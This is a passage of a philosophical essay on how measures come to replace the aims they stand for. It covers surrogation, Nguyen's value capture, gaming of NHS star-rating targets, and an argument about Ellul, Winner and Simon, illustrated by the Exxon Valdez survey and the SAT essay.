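People sometimes lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*, a study of firms that translate their strategy into a set of performance measures. They explain it with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A hotel manager who asks herself whether her guests are loyal may answer by recalling last month's survey score.

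It is hard to tell from ordinary business cases whether surrogation has happened. A favourite example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which used the number of products it sold to each customer as a measure of long-term relationships. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how the bank's employees, under intense pressure to sell, opened 3.5 million accounts without the customers' consent. But a clerk who opens a secret account in someone's name wants to keep his job, and surely does not think he is deepening a relationship. The executives may have been surrogating if they took the rising number of accounts to mean that customers were becoming more loyal, but the fraud alone cannot show that.

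Researchers therefore need to separate what people believe from what they gain. Choi and colleagues ran two experiments in which they varied how managers' pay was tied to the measures of a strategy. As they predicted, surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less common when it depended on several measures of the same aim. A likely reason is that two measures sometimes conflict. A hotel manager whose survey score rises while fewer guests return has to think about loyalty itself to decide which number better reflects it.

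Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse but does not seem to be necessary for it. In a later experiment, *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure was enough to produce the effect, even when nobody's pay depended on it. The paper also found support for the idea that treating the measure as the aim takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. This would explain why the cyclist picks the lightest bicycle even though nobody pays him to care about weight.

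Brain imaging offers some indirect support. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that brain regions more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active when people read phrases about measures than when they read phrases about strategy. So a survey score may be easier to think about than loyalty for the same reason that "table" is easier to think about than "justice", though this would not show that people confuse the score with loyalty.

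Managers are less likely to surrogate if they helped to choose the strategy, as Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in a follow-up study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*. This may be because someone who has compared several strategies remembers what the measure was for. Another experiment, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), found that measurement systems that managers can adapt reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

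These studies vary the original experiments rather than repeat them exactly, and they test business decisions under controlled conditions. They are good evidence that people can mistake a measure for the thing it stands for, but weaker evidence of how often this happens at work. In the hotel example, people at work may also see the guests every day.

Treating a measure as the aim also has its uses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* responds to the critics, but quotes a critical article in *Harvard Business Review* on why managers like metrics. That article says that strategy is abstract and metrics give it a form people can easily grasp. A manager who had to decide every morning what loyalty means might have no time left for the guests. The MIT Sloan article also quotes the historian Jerry Muller, who says that he objects to "metric fixation"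 and not to measurement.

### When the score becomes what people want

A manager who surrogates can discover her mistake. If she learns that a guest who gave the hotel full marks never came back, she may realise that she wanted something the survey did not measure. Nguyen is concerned with people who would no longer see a mistake, because they now want the score itself.

Nguyen begins with a relative's holiday in Europe. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners with two old friends, but the friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but put steps first because only steps had a clear number.

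His definition of value capture has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The person is in a setting, often an institution, that presents a simplified and usually numerical version of those values. That version then comes to dominate the person's reasoning without being adapted to his or her life. Using a number as a tool is not value capture. For example, someone who wants to feel better might aim at 10,000 steps a day for three months, then ask whether she feels better and change the goal if she doesn't. She is still choosing her goal by whether it helps her feel better.

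Nguyen also describes a less obvious case, which he calls application capture. A professor may sincerely say throughout her career that she values truth and understanding, but she judges each article's success by how many people cited it, and she begins to write more articles like the most cited ones. This resembles the library council that closes the wrong branch while every member still believes in the reading hour. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, had earlier used the term reverse adaptation for the wider process of adjusting human ends to fit the available means.

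The evidence that people's values really change comes mostly from interviews and observation. Some law students had a practical reason to look at the rankings, since employers look at them too. But Espeland and Sauder found that most of the students they studied seemed to care about the rankings directly, and assumed that they should try to get into the "best" school. Nguyen also cites the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. In a long report published with the ranking, the committee behind it called it a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it.

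That is evidence against the idea that people follow numbers only because someone pays them to. It does not prove that the governments' values had changed, because a minister may want a better rank to impress voters or embarrass a rival. To tell the difference, one would have to see whether the minister still pursued a better rank when nobody else was looking at the ranking.

Where value capture does happen, Nguyen thinks it harms people by interfering with how they find out which values suit them. Borrowing from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that they do this by living with values for a while and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. He does not object to values coming from outside, since everyone gets them from parents, friends and teachers, and he accepts that many people choose value capture, for example by buying a Fitbit in the hope that it will make them walk.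 When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He became happy when he began to look for elegant routes and climb them with control. He could not have learned to do this from the official difficulty scale, because its users need it to mean the same for everyone.

Nguyen compares adopting a ready-made value to clicking "agree" on a software licence. The person consents but has no say in the details. He thinks value capture is sometimes worth accepting despite this, because a standard value saves effort and lets strangers understand each other.

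In his new book, *The Score*, Nguyen asks why points can make a game absorbing and a job deadening. A chess player badly wants to win, but stops wanting it when the game is over. An academic cannot set aside her citation count in the same way, because it still matters each time she interviews for a job. According to Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that in value capture "the simplified version takes over".

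The argument about fit works best for hobbies and careers, where the person who holds the values also bears most of the consequences. It works less well when other people depend on the result. Over many years, a surgical team might adjust its standards to its own habits and temperament and be content with them, while its patients did worse than patients elsewhere. A standard measure that did not depend on the team's own view of its work could then save lives.

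### Targets in English hospitals

By 2001 the British government had reasons to want such measures. In the 1990s, children who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had died at a very high rate, though the official inquiry did not find that the staff were bad or uncaring. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, had killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. People had also complained about long waits for treatment for 40 years.

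That year the government began to publish annual ratings of the trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) in England. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, each trust received between zero and three stars, and the fifth and last set of ratings came out in July 2005. Gwyn Bevan, of the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, of Oxford University, studied the results. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they explain that the stars summarised about 50 kinds of target, of which a few key ones counted most. Managers of trusts that missed the key targets faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

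The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 percent did, although more people were using the departments. From 1996 ambulance services had a target to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 percent. Once the target became a key part of the star rating, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 percent.

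Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003, virtually no patients on England's waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, concluded there was "no doubt" that the approach had worked in England, where waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

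Some of the improvement was false. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under 8 minutes. Normally the number of calls falls gradually as response times lengthen, but at these trusts it jumped at 8 minutes and dropped just after. Trusts also differed implausibly in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening, from under 10 percent to more than 50 percent. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

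Patients' reports help show how much of the gain was real. In 2002–03, most hospital trusts reported that 90 percent of emergency patients were through within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients said so in a survey. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the patients' figure was 77 percent. Hospitals were probably overstating their performance by a wide margin in both years. But the patients' figure rose by 8 points, about as much as the official one, and it's hard to see how managers could have faked that.

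Other trusts met the target by redirecting effort. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Because patients had to reach a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, one trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

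There were also strong allegations that some ambulance trusts moved their depots from the countryside into towns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trust answers 700 urgent calls in town and 300 in the country. At first it reaches 70 percent of the town calls and 50 percent of the country calls in time, or 640 out of 1,000. After it moves the depots, it reaches 95 percent in town and 30 percent in the country, or 755 in total, so it meets the 75 percent target. Unlike a falsified time, this is a real gain, because the trust reaches 115 more people in time. But people in the country are worse off, and whether the trust has become more efficient depends on how much that matters. The target counts only the total, so it gives no separate weight to their loss.

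The worst documented harm happened at a large hospital that had to shorten waits for new eye patients. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number is probably higher. As with the mechanic and the apprentice, staff had limited hours and a strong reason to spend them on new patients, so the harm could happen without anyone falsifying a record or forgetting the clinic's purpose.

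Later research suggests that harm of this kind was not typical. "Incentives and targets in hospital care", a 2010 article by the economist Carol Propper and colleagues, compared England with Scotland. It found that the targets had shortened waits for planned treatment without drawing effort from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health when they went home. "Saving Lives by Tying Hands", by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimated that the four-hour target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14 percent. The target also distorted doctors' decisions, since hospitals admitted more patients, at some expense, to get them out of the emergency department in time.

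These results are averages, and a hospital can do much worse than the average. At Stafford Hospital, patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. The public inquiry under Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the trust failed them partly because it put national access targets, its finances and its application for a more independent status ahead of acceptable care.

Most of the evidence from England points to incentives. A manager who changes a response time from eight and a half minutes to under eight knows that the ambulance was late, so he can't have mistaken the number for the service itself. That mistake, called surrogation, is more likely among people who read the figures without seeing the patients. Bevan and Hood note that nobody systematically audited the data, and that a suspicious reader could infer that the government preferred not to look.

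The star ratings did little about the scandals that had made people distrust doctors. Neither the deaths at Bristol nor Shipman's murders would have lowered anyone's star rating, because the ratings did not cover such deaths. Researchers also found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

Bevan and Hood do not recommend that governments give up targets, since the alternatives also have problems. They suggest independent audits of the data, more in-person visits and random checks, which work like speed cameras when drivers may know where they are but not which ones are switched on. Shipman's case shows how a count can help and how it can be evaded. A statistical check on deaths in family practices, applied to old records, would have picked him out in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion,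 and Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below the threshold if he had known it.

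## The argument that measurement gives technique its ends

British ministers chose the star ratings and could have dropped them. To answer the ends-relativity objection, a defender of Ellul has to explain how a result can come to count when nobody has decided that it should, and not only how a chosen target distorts people's work.

The McNamara fallacy suggests an explanation. It leads to an argument for saving automatism, the rescue argument for short, which has four premises:

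1. Once people have fixed a result and measured it, comparing the measurements settles which method is best.
2. An organisation that has no end it can act on pursues whatever it can count.
3. What it can count depends on the measuring techniques at hand, and nobody decides this.
4. An aim acquired in this way does the work of a chosen end.

If all four are true, organisations select their methods without anyone first choosing an end.

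Suppose a school district wants to give children a good education, but nobody has defined that precisely enough to guide its teachers. The district does have a multiple-choice exam, because a company sells one that a machine can mark. It tries two ways of teaching English. The children who do weekly drills average 65 on the exam, and the children who write essays average 60, so the district adopts the drills. Nobody voted to make exam scores the purpose of English lessons, but anyone who inferred the district's aim from its decisions would conclude that they were. Ellul's condition that someone must stipulate "a desired result" then seems to be met in practice, and which group scored higher doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

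### Ends that shrink to fit the means

This argument draws mostly on Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner begins with the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person wants something, picks an instrument, uses it, and judges the result against the original aim. He thinks this is the exception in large modern systems, because hardly anyone takes part in the whole sequence. Someone who switches on a lamp had no say in how the power company generates electricity, and the engineer at the power station did not set the company's aims.

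In what Winner calls reverse adaptation, ends change to suit the means. A general wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car, and a wish to talk to distant friends becomes a wish for telephone service. People then need whatever keeps the car or the telephone working. Winner remarks that he voted for his electricity company every time he switched on his typewriter. Standards that suit machines also spread to activities they don't suit. His example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as taking in as many words per minute as possible. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted by Mars Hill Audio, similarly wrote that technique "turns means into ends".

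A person can come to want a car without measuring anything. Winner treats measurement as a further step. Organisations use other techniques to check how well their means are working, and each of these registers certain factors "while blocking out all others". People have to adapt to the measuring technique or it can't evaluate them. Winner's example is the American college entrance exam of the 1970s, which covered only what a student could show in pencil marks in four hours. He says it was not unusual for pupils to spend most of their last school year practising for it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam didn't require it.

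This evidence is thin, consisting of one official's remark and a general worry that pupils were writing worse, but it contains the second and third premises in outline. Winner concludes that once people's original ends have withered and they judge everything by instruments, they choose what to do and how to do it "almost as if by clockwork". He adds that only an extraordinary act of will could reopen the matter.

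The word "almost" matters because Winner grants that people are always at the controls in principle, and that markets substantially influence what inventors produce. He also says that all technologies have a purpose when people first design them. This supports a weaker conclusion than the rescue argument's. On his account, somebody chose an end, such as the education of children, but others later neglected it and now select methods by an end nobody chose. This may be enough for a defender of automatism, since the end that governs today's choices is the one that matters. But it also means that parents who remember what the school was for can object that it has gone wrong.

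### What Ellul said about ends

Winner attributes the clockwork to Ellul and quotes the passage on automatism in support. The part about measurement and exams is Winner's own. Ellul devoted a chapter of *The Technological System* to whether technology has ends and concluded that it has none.

When scientists explain the purpose of technical progress, Ellul says, they cite the happiness of mankind, but they can't say which kind of happiness. He thinks people add such purposes afterwards, because they don't like to appear subject to a mechanical process. In the medium term, each specialist aims at whatever lies just beyond what his field can already do. From day to day, a technician works because he has instruments that let him perform a certain task. Ellul concludes that technology advances only because it is "pushed from behind", not because it is heading towards a goal.

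In his examples the solution comes before the problem. Nobody was looking for a plastic that was transparent, unbreakable, warp-resistant and heatproof, he says, but once chemists had made one, called Makrolon, it became indispensable. He explains the moon flights the same way. Engineers flew into space because they had made enough progress in radio, fuels, metals and electronics to do it.

The moon landing is a bad example for him. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to a landing, the United States had sent one man into space, for fifteen minutes. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and much of the ability to reach the moon came later, because Congress paid for it. Americans stopped landing there in 1972, although they still could.

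Another of Ellul's examples fits his conclusion badly. In the 1950s the French state chose reactors that ran on natural uranium because it wanted to be independent of the United States. In 1969 it abandoned them for reactors that ran on enriched uranium, like the American ones. Ellul takes this as evidence that putting politics before technology normally leads to failure. He may be right about the reactors, but a political end had directed their design for some fifteen years.

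Some passages in the chapter do sound like the rescue argument. Ellul writes that we can do anything without knowing why, and that the system itself will supply the reason. Borrowing from Boli-Bennet, he describes how people replace an ideal they can't reach with smaller goals they can. For example, people in the eighteenth century wanted happiness, and in the nineteenth they turned it into a series of technical improvements that added up to well-being. Ellul also repeats the point that planners justify new power stations by projecting future demand for electricity, though today's demand is partly a result of the stations that earlier planners built.

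But according to Ellul, the ends that appear in this way emerge during the process and have no effect on what technicians do. In the rescue argument, by contrast, the default end determines which method wins, so people must have it before they compare the methods. Ellul also treats a goal that seemed obvious to everyone as a future danger, which would close the system completely. He had doubts about numbers too, and writes in *The Technological Society* that the largest realm of technique's effects "is not reducible to numbers". That remark concerns the effects of technique rather than the choice of methods, and his passage on automatism does rely on measurement, but he didn't argue that measurement supplies the ends.

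The rescue argument is therefore a reconstruction that combines Winner's passage on measurement with Ellul's account of shrinking ideals. It contradicts Ellul by giving the default end any role in directing technical change. A defender has a good reason to depart from him here, because "most efficient" has no meaning if no end directs technical change, and the passage on automatism depends on that phrase. On the reading in *Technique and Control*, the goals that technique serves come from the organisation, but how the organisation got those goals still has to be explained.

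### Whether one measure settles the method

The best case for the first premise comes from Herbert Simon. In an essay on rationality, he wrote that once a person's goals are given, rational behaviour "is determined entirely by the characteristics of the environment". His example is finding the cheapest adequate diet. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest year's food that would give a man the recommended amounts of nine nutrients. His answer was flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried beans, for $39.93 at 1939 prices. Two years later, clerks with desk calculators found the exact minimum, which was 24 cents lower. This required no judgement, which fits Ellul's claim that a machine could do the choosing.

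Stigler did not recommend that anyone eat this diet. He had left taste and variety out of the problem, and the calculation was mechanical only because he had already decided what to include. Simon says more generally in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that any model of rational choice contains assumptions about which variables people can optimise and which they must take as fixed.

A defender could reply that the first premise already allows for this, since it applies only once the result is fixed. But people can agree on one result, measure it in one unit, and still have choices to make. Take two power stations that would supply the same electricity for 40 years, with invented figures. The nuclear station costs £600 million more to build, and the gas station costs £40 million a year more to run. Over 40 years the nuclear station saves £1,600 million in running costs, so it looks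 much cheaper. But most people count a pound saved in thirty years' time as worth less than a pound today. If its value falls by a rate *r* for each year of waiting, the savings are worth

40 × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁴⁰) / *r*

in millions of pounds today. The table compares this with the extra £600 million.

| Yearly rate *r* | Value today of the savings | Cheaper station |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | £854 million | Nuclear |
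| 6 percent | £602 million | Almost level |
| 8 percent | £477 million | Gas |

Engineers cannot learn *r* from the building and running costs, however carefully they measure them. In 2003 the British Treasury lowered the rate it used for public projects from 6 percent to 3.5 percent. That decision alone would turn a near tie between these two stations into a clear win for nuclear power.

Measurement also leaves open how much risk to accept. Suppose every child in the school district who wrote essays scored 60, while half of those who did drills scored 80 and the other half 50. The drills have the higher average, 65 against 60, but if the pass mark is 55, all the essay writers pass and half the drilled children fail. The same scores support either method, depending on how much the district minds leaving some children behind.

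The defender can reasonably reply to both examples that measures usually come with such matters already settled. The exam takes place once a year and the company reports an average, so the district adopts a one-year horizon and ignores the spread of scores without having chosen to do either. A firm gets its horizon from quarterly accounts in the same way. A default end can therefore be more complete than the word "score" suggests.

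This works as long as one summary figure dominates. If the company reports both the average and the pass rate, officials have to choose between them. The difference between 65 and 60 also does not show whether five points are worth another £200 a child. The defender can amend the first premise to say that comparison settles the method once people have fixed the result, the period, the attitude to risk and the acceptable cost. The amended premise is nearly a truism, and it makes the second premise harder to defend, because the defender must now show that organisations get all four by default.

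### Organisations that maximise nothing

Some of the best-known studies of decision-making suggest that organisations don't pursue any single quantity very consistently. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagines an official responsible for inflation policy. In principle he should list everything that matters, such as full employment and people's small savings, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and then compare every possible policy. Nobody could do this, so he adopts the simple goal of keeping prices level, "either explicitly or without conscious thought", and would admit if pressed that he was ignoring many other values.

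So far this supports the defender's argument, because the official has acquired a simple aim, perhaps without noticing, and governments measure prices carefully. But Lindblom then says the official compares a few familiar policies and finds that each offers a different mixture of benefits. Suppose one policy would bring 2 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment, and another would bring 4 percent of each. If he picks the second, he has decided that two points of unemployment matter more than two points of inflation, which he may not have known he thought until then. Lindblom says the official chooses among values and among instruments in a single step. Both figures are easy to get, so ease of counting can't explain the choice.

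A policy can succeed without any shared aim. University of Utah's *Muddling Through* sets out Lindblom's contrast between the textbook method, in which people isolate the ends before looking for means, and the method he describes, in which they do not separate the two. Lindblom thought that officials using his method judge a policy by whether people can agree on it. His example was the American old-age insurance programme, which both liberals and conservatives in Congress kept voting to extend. Liberals wanted to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives hoped that unions would demand fewer private pensions.

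Banfield (1959), an American political scientist, is blunter. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, he wrote that organisations generally "engage in opportunistic decision-making rather than in planning", and that the plans they do make don't come from carefully comparing alternatives. Lindblom's recommendation that officials should muddle through remains disputed, but his criticism of the textbook method has held up better, as the political scientist Jonathan Bendor concludes in *Incrementalism* (2015).

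Simon's alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means looking through the options until one is good enough and then stopping. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a house seller who might treat $15,000 as an acceptable price. She doesn't need to know the highest price any buyer in the country would pay.

The defender can accept all this about satisficing and keep the second premise, because a seller who wants $15,000 is still pursuing a number. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes Simon himself in a passage that supports the defender, where he says that one way organisations cope with complexity is to "replace abstract, global goals with tangible sub-goals". A countable goal is about as tangible as a goal can be, so organisations that are content with "good enough" may still acquire their aims by default, as the second premise requires.

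But satisficing is then a problem for the first premise. Suppose a hospital has to treat 95 percent of its emergency patients within four hours, and three different reorganisations would achieve 96, 97 and 99 percent. A manager who satisfices will keep whichever she tries first, which may depend on where she worked before. The count gives her an aim but doesn't determine her method, and automatism requires it to do both.

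Simon thought that people raise their standards when they find them easy to meet, and the defender can use this too. If the target goes up to 97 percent and then to 98, only the third reorganisation meets it, and a manager who never meant to maximise ends up with the best method. But this depends on someone continuing to raise the target, and in 2010 the British government lowered the four-hour target from 98 percent to 95.

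### Competition between organisations

A stronger reply is that competition from rivals will raise the standard. If one firm cuts its costs by 2 percent a year and another is content with 1 percent, after twenty years the second firm's costs are about 22 percent higher than the first's. It may go out of business even if its managers were satisfied every year. On this view it doesn't matter that people muddle through, because the organisations that happen on better methods will survive. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* gives this some support, reporting the economist John Conlisk's view that how far people depart from optimising depends partly on incentives and market discipline. Ellul makes a similar point about states, asking how technology could fail to serve military power as long as nations compete.

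Winner thinks that large organisations mostly escape the market. He follows the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described firms that buy their suppliers, dictate prices to smaller companies, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Later events have weakened this answer. General Motors and U.S. Steel, two of Galbraith's examples, both lost much of their market to foreign rivals, and General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. But this took decades, and a firm can use many second-best methods in that time.

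Simon disagreed that competition favours those who try to optimise. According to Harter's *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival* (2014), Simon thought that experts often recommend unrealistic or impossible methods of optimisation, and that following their advice can threaten an organisation's survival. For example, a firm that spends a year finding the ideal price for its product may lose its customers to a competitor that guessed a price in a week.

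A deeper problem with using competition to support the rescue argument is that competition rewards whatever keeps an organisation going, which may not be what the organisation counts. A bakery that maximises loaves and lets the bread go stale will lose to one whose owner keeps no figures and bakes well. Where competition is strong, it eliminates firms that pursue the wrong number and pushes the survivors towards staying in business, an end they did not get from their measuring techniques. Where competition is weak, as it often is among schools and government departments, a convenient number can remain the aim for years, but nothing forces anyone to find the method that scores best on it.

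Competition supports the argument most when rivals compete over the count itself, as American law schools did in the magazine ranking and battalion commanders did in Vietnam. Both had a number to pursue and a strong reason to find whatever method raised it most. But the magazine's editors had chosen what their ranking would count, and the commanders' superiors had chosen to judge them by body count.

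## Whether instruments decide what is counted, and whether a default is a choice

The school district in the rescue argument pursued exam scores because a company sold an exam that a machine could mark. According to the third premise, organisations in general get their aims this way, because what they can count depends on the available measuring techniques and nobody decides it. But the district could also have counted the days children attended, the books they borrowed or the words in their essays. People can count almost anything in a school, so being able to count exam scores doesn't explain why the district pursued them.

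### The most convenient count

A defender of Ellul can answer that some counts are easier to get and use than others. Officials will prefer a figure that is cheap, comes quickly and lets them compare one school with another. Suppose a district could judge its English teaching in any of these ways (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Cost per child | Wait for a result | Comparison between schools |
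|---|---|---|---|
| Days attended | Almost nothing | A day | Easy |
| Multiple-choice exam | £5 | 2 weeks | Easy |
| Essay marked by two teachers | £20 | 2 months | Rough |
| What former pupils read at 25 | £100 | 10 years or more | Rough |

This explains why the district prefers the exam to the essay, and the essay to tracking down its former pupils. But it does not explain why the district prefers the exam to attendance, which is cheaper, quicker and just as easy to compare. The officials reject attendance because they know that a child can come to every lesson and learn no English. They already have a rough idea of what the lessons are for, and they use convenience only to choose among the measures that seem relevant to that purpose.

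The defender can accept this and weaken the premise to the claim that a vague purpose determines the candidates and convenience determines which one is used. This is close to Winner's view that somebody once had an end in mind and others later lost sight of it.

Which figure is convenient also depends on who wants it. A head teacher who wants to know which of her pupils need help can use their teachers' grades, which are free. A university choosing between applicants from a thousand schools may distrust grades, because schools grade to different standards. Richard Atkinson, a psychologist and former president of the University of California, says in a 2009 lecture, *The New SAT*, that high-school grades nonetheless predict college results better than admissions tests do. A university that also requires a test gets scores it can compare across schools, which the head teacher needs much less.

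### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The easiest losses to count were those with a market price, such as the fish that local crews could no longer catch. Alaska also wanted compensation for people who would never visit the coast but cared that it was unspoiled. The economist John Krutilla had argued in 1967 that these people lose something real. A few months after the spill, a federal appeals court ruled that damages for harm to nature could include such losses.

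The state paid for a survey to estimate them. Interviewers visited about 1,000 homes across the United States, described the spill, and asked people whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another one if it cost their household a stated amount in tax. The researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31. Multiplying this by about 91 million households gave $2.8 billion.

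Economists had used similar surveys since the 1960s, well before the spill, mostly to value recreation such as hunting. But the surveys were expensive and slow, and many economists distrusted them. When researchers working for Exxon ran one, people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, which suggests that they were expressing goodwill rather than naming a price. A government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could still give courts a starting point. Alaska used this costly and disputed method because the convenient figures left out something it wanted to count.

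The choice of method affected the form in which the state claimed this loss, though not whether the loss counted. A survey of this kind turns people's concern for a place into the amount they would pay, so it has no good way to record the view of someone who thinks the coast should not have a price.

### National happiness

In both Bhutan and Britain, a leader took an interest in people's well-being before officials measured it. The king of Bhutan said in the 1970s that his country's happiness mattered more than its output, but researchers there began surveying people for a happiness index only in the 2000s. In Britain, David Cameron's government asked the national statistics office in 2010 to measure well-being, and the following year the office began asking people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

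The British case also shows that an organisation can have a convenient figure and do little with it. Interviewers add only four questions about personal well-being to an existing survey, and officials can use the regular results to compare towns and regions. But British governments still talk mainly about growth and borrowing. One reason may be that the average hardly moves. Life satisfaction rose from about 7.4 in 2012 to about 7.7 in 2019, and no minister could easily say which policy had raised it.

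Economic output is a better example for the defender. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated American national income in the early 1930s because the Senate wanted to know how far it had fallen in the Depression. He warned in his 1934 report that a nation's welfare can scarcely be inferred from its national income. Governments later made growth in output a leading aim anyway, and many people who pursue it today have probably never considered why. Still, ministers sometimes adopted the aim openly, as in 1961, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set a target of 50 percent growth over the decade.

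### Ethnic statistics in France and the United States

Asselineau, Grolleau and Mzoughi argue in *A Good Servant But a Poor Master* (2022) that deciding whether to measure something can itself reflect a policy, or even a conception of society. They give the example of French law, which forbids collecting statistics on racial or ethnic origin, partly to support the idea that all citizens are equal, while such statistics are common in the United States.

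A 1978 French law restricts the use of data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin but allows exceptions, for example where people consent. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of discrimination could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race. French statisticians therefore record where people and their parents were born, which lets them compare the children of immigrants with other French people. But official figures can't easily show whether employers discriminate against black citizens whose families have been French for generations. The American census, by contrast, has asked about race since 1790.

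The measuring technique is the same in both countries. It is cheap and quick, since anyone can print a question and a row of boxes on a form. The difference is due to French legislators and judges, who were willing to state their reasons.

A French mayor drafting a jobs policy did not make this law and cannot change the categories in his statistics, and most people who use official figures are in the same position. A defender might point this out, but it supports a narrower premise than the original one, because somebody else decided what the mayor would be able to count.

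### The essay in the SAT

Winner's example, the American college entrance exam called the SAT, has changed considerably since he wrote about it. The non-profit College Board owns the exam. According to Atkinson, the board's first exams in 1901 were written papers on school subjects. In 1926 it introduced the SAT, an easily scored multiple-choice test meant to measure a pupil's aptitude for learning, regardless of what they had been taught. The Harvard Gazette's *A century of the SAT* (2026) reports that the first version had 315 questions to answer in 97 minutes, or about 18 seconds per question.

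The test became important because people had a use for it. Harvard began giving it to scholarship candidates in 1934 because its president, James Conant, wanted to find talented students outside the private schools that usually supplied them. Easy scoring surely helped the test spread, but Harvard adopted it for a purpose it had already chosen.

The University of California had the same test available but changed how it used it over the years, as Atkinson (2005) recounts in *College Admissions and the SAT*. In 1960 a faculty board compared the SAT with subject tests, found that neither added much to school grades, and required neither. In 1968 the university began requiring both but ignored the SAT scores in ordinary admissions. It added them to the regular formula in 1979, when it was admitting students well below the top eighth of high-school graduates it was supposed to serve. In 1995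 it gave the subject tests three times the weight of the SAT.

Atkinson had been concerned about the SAT since the late 1940s, when he was an undergraduate at the University of Chicago and many of its faculty criticised the test. In the 1990s he found his sixth-grade granddaughter memorising obscure words to prepare for it, and he drafted an article arguing that admissions tests should cover what pupils had learned and include an essay. In 2001, as president of the University of California, he proposed that it stop requiring the SAT. Two of the university's researchers then studied about 78,000 of its students. School grades and subject tests together explained 22.2 percent of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the SAT raised this only to 22.3 percent. The subject test in writing was the best single predictor among the tests.

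The university was the SAT's biggest customer. Its threat to drop the test was largely responsible for the 2005 revision, which added a 25-minute essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revised SAT is better grade predictor, study finds*. Atkinson wrote that the most important reason for changing the test was to tell pupils and teachers that learning to write mattered.

So the wish to have pupils write came before the new instrument, whereas the third premise puts the instrument first. But the result supports Winner's fear that schools adapt to the test. Atkinson reports that his granddaughter's school began setting a 25-minute essay once a week, which is practice for a 25-minute essay but not necessarily for any other kind. The College Board had heard the teachers' warning about writing that Winner mentions about thirty years earlier, but it changed the test only after its largest customer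 made a threat. Winner had predicted that only an extraordinary act of will could change it.

The College Board (2014) made the SAT essay optional from 2016, saying that it had added little to the test's power to predict college results and that admissions officers disagreed about its value. By July 2018 fewer than 25 colleges required it, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Reaching Higher NH (2018), an education policy group. Princeton's dean of admission still thought the essay was "actually a very good test", but the university worried that the extra cost and trouble would put some applicants off. Brown University's *Brown eliminates SAT essay, ACT writing test requirement for applicants* (2018) gives a similar reason. Nearly 8,000 schools offered the SAT free during the school day, but not all included the essay, so some poorer pupils would have had to take it separately.

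These colleges gave up a measure because it was inconvenient, even though some of them valued it, which is what the defender's argument predicts. But they also wanted more applicants from poor families, and they had to weigh that against information about how well applicants wrote. Princeton began to require a graded piece of schoolwork instead, so it still wanted evidence that applicants could write.

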